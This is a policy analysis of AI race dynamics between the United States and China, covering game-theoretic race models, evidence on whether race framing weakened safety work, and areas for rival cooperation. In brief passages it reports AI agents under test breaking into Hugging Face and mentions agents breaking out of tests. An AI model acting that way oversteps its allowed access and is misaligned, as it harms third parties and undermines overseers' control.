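In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states for the same dangerous military technology. Its decisiveness parameter, m, measures how far a small lead determines the winner. A state that is ahead by 0.2 after both states' precautions are deducted wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 88 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*.

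More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness (m) also affects whether it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities. In an example with high enmity (0.9), this knowledge makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. If luck matters a lot, states that are close in the race gain little by cutting corners, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. If every small advantage counts, two states that know they are close will both take large risks.

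Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented some of that race, but it can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 proved that the Soviet Union had a satellite, and President Eisenhower responded by speeding up an American programme that was only months behind. These examples make the mechanism plausible but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to fit the model.

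They also warn that hype can be dangerous in itself. A government that wrongly expects fast, certain progress will overestimate how decisive the race is and cut corners on safety for little gain. Their 2023 example, excitement about language models, no longer looks like a good one, but the warning applies to any claim that a few months' lead will be decisive.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend it so that the loser's tests also add to the danger. Both sides then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This extension fits AI particularly well because several companies already run frontier models, and any of them could have a serious accident before anyone has won.

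### The capable follower

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a less reassuring conclusion about leads in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which they describe as a preliminary draft. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. States have a reason to wait because one that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can win without any risk.

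A country that is behind will deploy its technology before it knows how to do so safely if it hates the idea of losing and has a reasonable chance of winning with inferior technology. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers the risk to everyone. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, which cannot happen in the two-team formula above.

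Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, whether a gap or a tie between two states is more dangerous depends on their enmity multiplied by the chance that the less advanced technology will end the contest. When this product is high, a gap is more dangerous. When it is lower, the follower waits and a tie is more dangerous. When it is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

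A follower with almost no chance of winning will usually give up, so the danger comes from one that is behind but still capable. Chinese developers seem closer to the second case, so the current American lead may be large enough to worry Beijing but too small to make it give up. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help the follower catch up or the leader pull away, but suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

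Their other main result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The two states can then settle on waiting while one is ahead, and on using a weaker version if they draw level. If research cuts the chance to 16 per cent, both will always deploy the most powerful version they have, and a disaster at some point in the race becomes more likely. Economists call this risk compensation. The research helps overall only if it makes the technology much safer still.

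This is a real objection to sharing every small advance in safety with a rival, and Stafford and colleagues say researchers should sometimes wait until they have made more progress. The objection is strongest for weapons that governments are holding back for fear of accidents. Where states would deploy their most powerful systems anyway, making those systems safer reduces the danger. Enmity itself never reduces the risk in this model, but it makes such deployment more likely, so the case for sharing safety research may be strongest between the bitterest rivals.

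### What changes when rivals can respond to each other

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot reward a rival for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like. The paper is mainly about companies, but they think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

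Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 (standing still) and 1 (a firm's top speed). Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's progress raises its own profits at rate a and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, b.

In the simplest version, a constant risk, h, begins as soon as either firm gets ahead of safety research. If both race instead of keeping pace with that research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), but they face the risk h. If h is smaller than this gain, both prefer to race and restraint cannot last. If one firm is ahead of a rival that will race regardless, the leader can avoid the risk for a while by slowing down, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a. It slows down only if h is larger than that.

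With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, and above 1 permanent racing is no longer stable. Between the limits, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm does best by matching what it expects the other to do. The threat that both will race forever once either does can keep them holding back.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a risk of 0.6 can no longer sustain a race. The model takes the speed of safety research as given, but this result suggests that sharing the research has a benefit missing from the one-shot models. Sharing would narrow the gap between the safe speed and top speed, so a firm would give up less by being careful.

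Information about rivals can also help sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models private for a time before deploying them. At middling levels of risk, restraint can survive only if that delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners in a single contest, but in a continuing relationship it lets the team check that the rival is keeping its word. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful when the two sides have an agreement to enforce.

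### Paying for verification

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds inspections to a model of two countries that agree to pause frontier development. Each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it starts developing again, and both get 1.

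If the chance of getting caught in time is q, cheating is worth q + 3.2(1 − q) points. This equals the 2.5 points from keeping the agreement when q is about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would miss most attempts, which agrees with Katzke and Futerman's view that verification need not be close to perfect. But at that level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

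The agreement becomes harder to enforce as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a country that cheated could catch up faster. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors must work harder as that time shrinks, and neither country will pay more for them than it gains from the agreement. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

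| Change to the example | How long the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | They never start |

Gan chose these figures as illustrations, and says no evidence guides some of the values behind the scores. Two assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that inspections cost only money, whereas in practice they may also reveal military secrets. The second, made in Gan's main case, is that the first country to finish developing advanced AI removes the danger from both countries' systems. Under that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent after a 24-month joint pause, compared with 80 per cent if both race at full speed. If each country's system instead stays dangerous until that country finishes its own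 development, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leading country shares other technical discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue one risky technology. The deal needs no outside enforcer as long as each country gains more by continuing the exchange than by ending it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, whether the deal can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

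### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single player, but American companies race each other as well as China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to artificial general intelligence between two identical players, lists this simplification among its limitations. If an American company's closest rival is another American company, a larger national lead over China does not widen the narrow gap between the two companies that makes them cut corners on safety.

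The models also rest on the assumption that safety slows development. Testing can delay a release, but a more reliable system may also win more customers or be more useful to an army, as the Trump administration argued when it asked for research on control and robustness. Competition can encourage safety work that improves the product. The trade-off is more realistic for precautions against rare catastrophes, which customers cannot easily see.

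Finally, the models usually assume that both sides feel the same enmity and know it. In reality, each government has to guess how badly the other would take defeat. A leader that underestimates its rival's fear of defeat will be too cautious and may lose to a less careful rival.

### Is race framing a change in enmity?

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two reasons for enmity. The states may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would be very harmful whoever won. Describing AI as a race that one side must win can raise enmity for both reasons, by making the rival seem more hostile and the prize seem larger. Trump's statement that "Whoever wins SI wins" was a claim about the prize, and if a government believes it, that government's enmity (e) goes up.

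High enmity can be justified. If a rival would really use AI to dominate its neighbours, the neighbours are right to think losing would be terrible. In the model, race framing adds to the danger whether or not it is accurate, but a government would be foolish to abandon a correct belief. It would do better to make losing less terrible, for example with guarantees that the winner will share the benefits or accept limits on how it uses its systems.

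If the two sides had different levels of enmity, the leader's safety would depend on the follower's enmity, because the formula s = D/e comes from the follower's choice between overtaking and losing. So while the United States is ahead, an American speech about winning would affect safety mainly by making Chinese leaders more afraid of defeat. American officials may think of such speeches as a way to motivate their own companies and miss this effect.

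A more extreme form of race framing leaves the disaster out of the calculation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". It also assumes that safety work slows progress, and concludes that countries will cut safety to the lowest workable level. That conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, in which a catastrophe does not reduce anyone's security. The model fairly describes a government that thinks only about its rival, but it is much weaker evidence that governments must think that way.

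Race framing could do more than increase enmity. Calling AI a sprint with a finish line could also make governments think the contest is more decisive than it is, which raises m in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where either racing or restraint can last, a speech could do harm just by convincing each side that the other will race. Both would then race, even if neither feared losing more than before.

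## Does race framing weaken safety work at home?

The models predict that describing AI as a race could make governments and companies less careful. To show that this has happened in a real case, one would have to establish that the race framing came first, that safety work (research, testing or rules) then shrank or changed, and that neither commercial pressure nor a change of government explains the result equally well.

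The last of these is usually the hardest to establish. A company that sells AI has reasons to resist regulation whoever its foreign rivals are, and it may mention China only because the argument persuades policymakers in Washington. A new government may cut its predecessor's programmes because it dislikes them.

Race framing does not seem to be enough by itself to weaken safety work at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who said that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. Yet those officials set up the AI Safety Institute and made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Safety policy changed with the next government, although the talk of a race continued. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

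### How talk of a race could do damage

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of an AI race and an actual race as separate risks. Either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead, but they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

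Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The fiction is the specific story that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government also has not tried to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably need to do. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

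*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if the American story of a race takes hold. Transformer gives a small example of how Chinese safety work might suffer. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but the lost safety work would be in China, so American debates would not reveal it.

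Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sees more of a race on the Chinese side. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he writes that Chinese leaders also present AI as a contest for national survival and then drop rules that might slow it. He cites Xi's speeches about seizing the high ground in AI, and the July 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Abiri and Ó hÉigeartaigh may both be right, because Chinese officials can compete over chips and industry without racing to AGI.

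The 2023 rules are a doubtful case of crowding out, though. They kept content controls and security assessments, and the Chinese government might have dropped licensing to help its AI industry grow, with no rival in mind. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence from Beijing is circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private.

Most of his paper concerns what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. The belief rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects:

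- **A lead gained by deregulating would last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The lags that evaluators measured in 2026 suggest that the lead is short but has not disappeared.
- **Regulation slows innovation a great deal.** He replies that good rules often help companies. But much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation, and a delay of a few months may matter more in AI than in car-making.
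- **The extra speed makes the country safer on balance.** He expects deregulation to increase the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation first, then biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

Abiri focuses more on whether deregulation is beneficial than on what caused it. He quotes many politicians and companies who use the race to argue against rules, but this does not show that the rules would have passed otherwise. One of his examples suggests that race framing can also support regulation. When Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, launched his plan to regulate AI in 2023, he warned that China could set the rules for the technology.

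In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a harm that would not show up in budgets. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race to lower the standard for military AI. In their account, developers keep using engineering terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose, but no longer do what the terms require.

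They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people, with a target of 0.1. He thought engineers should measure such risks but let the public and its representatives decide which were acceptable.

Starr did much of this work during a real arms race, so a race evidently does not have to lower every safety standard. But weapons plants were run less carefully than civilian reactors, and Hanford, which made plutonium for American bombs, contaminated its surroundings for decades. Perhaps a race harms safety most in projects that governments consider essential to winning.

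### What companies told the White House in 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its planned Action Plan. The table draws on Abiri's quotations from four companies' replies.

| Company | How it described the contest | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from a patchwork of state rules |
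| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy decisions will settle | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | Chinese efforts to build powerful dual-use systems | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, and a government able to assess powerful models quickly |
| Amazon | A matter of economic and national security interests | Policies that favour "technological dynamism and open markets" |

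Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that every policy proposal mentioned it, including one for looser copyright limits on training data. This looks like ordinary lobbying in the language of national security, but that language came partly from the government. Trump's order commissioning the plan had already set the goal of "global AI dominance", which Google quoted with approval. It is therefore impossible to tell from the submissions whether companies persuaded officials or told them what they wanted to hear.

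Companies had used the argument for years. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI Manhattan Project, and one official later decided this was a sales pitch. Transformer is not neutral, since its author is writing a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. It also discloses that its main funder supported some of the organisations that shaped Biden's China policy.

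Anthropic and OpenAI also cited national security when they asked to work more closely with the government on testing and threats. Race framing seems to favour safety work that looks like defence and to count against anything that looks like bureaucracy.

### Experiments and polls

No published experiment seems to have compared support for AI safety rules among people who had and had not heard AI described as a race. The closest is an American survey from 2018, which appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, told all its respondents that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. It then gave some of them one of three short news articles:

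- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then gave their views on two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if America gave up some of its advantages.

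Only the Musk article clearly changed people's views, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The article about staying ahead did little. Everyone in the study, including the comparison group, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measures only what a further message adds to race framing. The weak result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nationalist messages, or race framing itself, have little effect. The correlation between respondents' answers on the two proposals was only −0.05, so they didn't treat the proposals as alternatives.

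*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports a randomised online experiment that came closer to testing the framing itself. Reminding internet users in China of the country's technological conflict with the US, including competition in AI, made them more willing to share their personal data. This is some evidence that people accept less protection when they are thinking about a foreign rival, although the experiment was about giving up privacy rather than safety tests.

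In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

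The researchers had expected more caution when the maximum risk was higher, but players took the unsafe option about as often at 60 per cent as at 90. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous choice. In the fullest statistical models, an unsafe choice by one player raised the odds of an unsafe choice by the other in the next round by 80 to 90 per cent.

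The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han explored the effect only after their main predictions had failed, and whether it is statistically significant depends on whether the model includes each player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to repeat it than those behind.

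Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the game does not test the effect of race framing. But if people copy a rival's recklessness, talk of a reckless rival could make them less careful. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, expecting a rival to race can start a race.

Polls suggest that talk of a race has not turned the American public against safety rules. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The 2025 survey in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also found wide support for US leadership. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters were made to choose in April 2026, most wanted stricter rules even if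 China might take the lead.

TIME reported a similar result from an earlier poll. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) also reported one, although a campaign group for artists had commissioned the survey it covered. Answers to such questions can depend heavily on the wording.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry between the two leading AI powers could explain this difference, but people in powerful countries may just expect their own governments to handle AI. If race framing weakens American safety work, it probably does so more through officials and lobbyists than through voters.

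### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

The best-documented American case is an executive order from 2026. According to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026), the Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that the company said could exploit software weaknesses at unprecedented speed. Officials then drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to advanced models for up to 90 days before release, though some companies wanted 14 days.

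CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that the draft order would have the National Security Agency run classified tests and would also give early access to testers in sectors such as finance and health care.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues, 2026, *Trump delays AI order over concerns about China race*).

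Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the new limit was 30 days. The order also said that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing of new models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

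Trump gave the race as his reason before the review period shrank by two-thirds. Commercial pressure can explain the cut, which did not follow a change of government. Kahn (2026) reported that Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had lobbied Trump not to sign. A source told Axios that Sacks then secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Freifeld and colleagues noted that industry advocates feared slower releases would hurt profits. Trump may have been sincerely worried about China and still have heard the argument from people with money at stake.

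Whether safety work fell also depends on the comparison. The order gave the government up to 60 fewer days with each model than the draft would have. But it also created a formal process that the government lacked the year before, although agencies had already tested some models before release. National security concerns led to the order and were also Trump's reason for delaying it.

A former federal official told CyberScoop that the administration's early hostility to guardrails had left it without a better word for what it now wanted to do. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models. Officials could still arrange tests, but they had made those tests harder to defend.

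Trump's administration has continued to avoid binding rules, and the White House accord of September 2026 was voluntary. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a stalled draft order for a self-regulatory body covering frontier developers, though we can't tell from the stall alone who or what stopped it.

Race framing is part of the political opposition to regulation. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported Senator Ted Cruz's argument that beating China had to take priority. But Congress had not passed binding safety rules for frontier models under Biden either. Blaming the framing for the absence of a law would require showing that Congress would otherwise have passed one.

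### The renamed safety institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team to study criminal misuse. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess foreign systems and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

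It is clearer that safety work changed than that it shrank. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and both institutes were still testing frontier models in 2026. The American centre's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 show that rivalry can create safety work, since officials wanted to know what Chinese models could do. Rivalry gave them no similar reason to support research on bias. Foreign partners may find it harder to trust a testing body that has to promote American dominance in standards.

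A change of government explains the American renaming at least as well as race framing does. Labour was in office before and after Britain's renaming, but its ministers spoke mainly of crime, security and economic growth, and much less of a contest with China. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, warn that a two-sided account leaves out what other countries want. The British government may have wanted to stay close to Washington, in which case the American framing would have affected Britain indirectly.

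### State laws passed during the race

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. Transformer reported that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated reason was that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them.

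Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, two months after the Action Plan appeared. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026.

The race argument also failed in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China, Abiri reports. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many senators had reasons unrelated to China, including protecting children and states' rights, but the prospect of losing to China did not outweigh them.

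Race framing has not stopped states from regulating AI, but it could have weakened the laws they passed. California's SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The companies that warned about China also had a commercial interest in a lighter law, so the California case doesn't show how much of the difference, if any, was due to race framing.

### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

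From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy so that pausing depended on its lead over competitors. The new policy resembles the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a developer can be more careful the further ahead it is. If every company adopted such a policy, only the leader would ever have to pause, and in a close race probably no company would.

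Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had linked pausing to national rivalry long before this change. Abiri quotes him telling Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and it could have adopted the same policy even without China. The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakens safety promises, but weak evidence that race framing between countries does. Anthropic could fairly reply that stopping alone protects nobody if less careful developers carry on, though every other company in the race can make the same argument.

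Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. They did this while still competing, so the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, that companies in a race can never stop, is false. Without rivals, they might still have stopped sooner or for longer. OpenAI's pause came after agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, and stopping is easier to justify after an accident than as a precaution.

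*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but Trump refused because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China. Some of these companies had warned about China in 2025, and companies had used competition with China as an argument against regulation.

This is the strongest case for an effect of race framing, because the government had not changed and some of the leading companies were asking for restraint, but it is not conclusive. Trump's allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving. A slowdown might protect the companies already ahead, and others may have lobbied against it. Trump was also refusing extra caution, which is different from cutting safety work already under way.

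## What can rival countries cooperate on while they compete?

In September 2026 Trump refused a coordinated slowdown, but on 20 November, just back from Shenzhen, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". Neither government had explained what the guardrails would be, how they would work or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

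Whoever fills in those details will have to find safety work that helps both countries without exposing either one's secrets or weakening its position. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for such technical work. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration. Governments coordinate when they announce the same goal and pursue it separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did in Seoul in 2024. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the British and American safety institutes did when they jointly tested an OpenAI model. The United States and China have coordinated a little on AI but have barely collaborated.

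American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, though Americans still write most of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

### Four ways cooperation can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a government would weigh before working with a rival on AI safety:

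- The work could make AI more capable in general, including in dangerous ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model better behaved, but also more useful.
- It could help the rival in particular. The rival might apply the joint results to its own strategic systems, or learn from the people and computers it gets access to along the way.
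- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Two countries that want to estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a power grid would have to discuss the weaknesses of a real grid.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

The United States, which is ahead, will probably worry more than China about helping its rival. Research could also advance dangerous capabilities in general, and that risk may be a reason not to do it, even alone.

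### Which research is easiest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas of research. The table condenses their assessments.

| Area | More capable AI in general | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Unlikely for most checks | Small if the check covers only agreed facts | Inspectors may learn about chips or security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
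| Protocols (shared rules and best practices) | Unlikely, since they write down what people already know | Minimal | Avoidable if they stay off national security practices | No access to systems, but countries can bend standards to their own interests |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possible, though probably small | Possible, but shared use makes a rival's progress easier to notice | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
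| Evaluations (testing what models can do) | Small, unless developers start chasing the scores | Serious if they share ways to get the most out of a model | High for cyber or weapons tests, low for tests of bias | Joint tests may require access to models |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas, without ruling out work on the other two.

Verification is a good candidate for cooperation because an inspector can check a claim without learning much else. If a company says it trained a model on a certain set of data, confirming or refuting that takes less access than finding out from scratch what the company used. Governments can also agree in advance how much an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed planes over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Despite the treaty's good technical design, the United States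 and Russia both left it as relations worsened.

Developing the checks jointly also has a practical benefit, because a country is more likely to trust an inspection device that its own engineers helped to build. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. This helped the two governments settle how to police a limit on underground tests that they had signed 14 years earlier. A jointly built device could still have a hidden flaw, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders who find faults.

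But researchers have only begun to develop ways to verify how much computing power a developer has used, and methods for proving that software meets its specification do not yet work for language models. So verification is a good subject for joint research, though governments can't yet rely on it to enforce a treaty. Gan's model of a pause assumed that inspectors could already verify compliance.

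Protocols are closer to practical use. Countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting model weights, while each keeps its own security measures private. Several Western companies already publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies have signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a government-linked institute, so countries could build on these. The main danger is political, since a country could push for standards that favour its own organisations. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese organisations have pushed through telecommunications standards that favoured them, though the researchers regard this as the exception.

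Evaluations are harder to cooperate on because a rival can learn from a good test how to improve its models. Testers once discovered that a language model did much better on many tasks if they told it to "think step by step", and developers later built the same technique into their products. An exchange about measuring false or biased answers would carry much less risk than one about cyberattacks, but cyberattacks worry both governments most.

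Bucknall and colleagues ranked these areas only by the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, so the ranking does not show which areas are most valuable. Some protocols may be safe to share partly because they change so little. Still, both of the easier areas avoid a problem in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where a small advance in safety tempts states to deploy a technology they would otherwise have held back. For example, agreeing on a common definition of an incident does not make anyone's AI model look safer to use.

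### Locks for nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy had ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces had some of the weapons close at hand and a rogue officer or a thief might have used one. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech that December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis.

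It made sense for the United States to explain its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Locks on Soviet weapons protected Americans even if the Soviet government gave nothing in return, so Washington needed no treaty, inspections or trust. The locks also did not make Soviet bombs more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on work by Jeffrey Ding, add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

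When China sought similar help in the 1990s, the United States declined. Relations were poor after the Tiananmen Square killings, but the technology had also changed. Ding argues that complex safety systems are much harder to share than simple ones because engineers have to work closely together to pass on what they know, which puts more secrets at risk.

AI safety today looks more like the 1990s case. Kennedy's engineers had a working lock for nuclear weapons that they could describe in a few sentences. Nobody has an equivalent for a very capable AI system, so rivals would have to do research together instead of handing over a finished idea. Unlike a lock on a bomb, many safety methods also improve the product, as human feedback did.

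Another difference is that the Soviet government controlled its weapons and could order its forces to fit the locks, whereas companies build most frontier AI models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. A safety method that the United States gave China would therefore help only if Chinese companies adopted it and their users left it in place.

The space race is a less useful precedent. Scott notes in *Beyond the Space Race* that it had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon, and that it also led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. AI improves continuously and has no agreed finish line, so a government that intends to win before it cooperates may never feel able to cooperate.

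As with the nuclear locks, a country can sometimes make itself safer by publishing its safety methods. If an American laboratory found a cheap way to stop agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) from breaking out of a test, the United States would benefit if Chinese laboratories used it too, as long as the method didn't also make their agents much more capable.

### From Geneva to Washington

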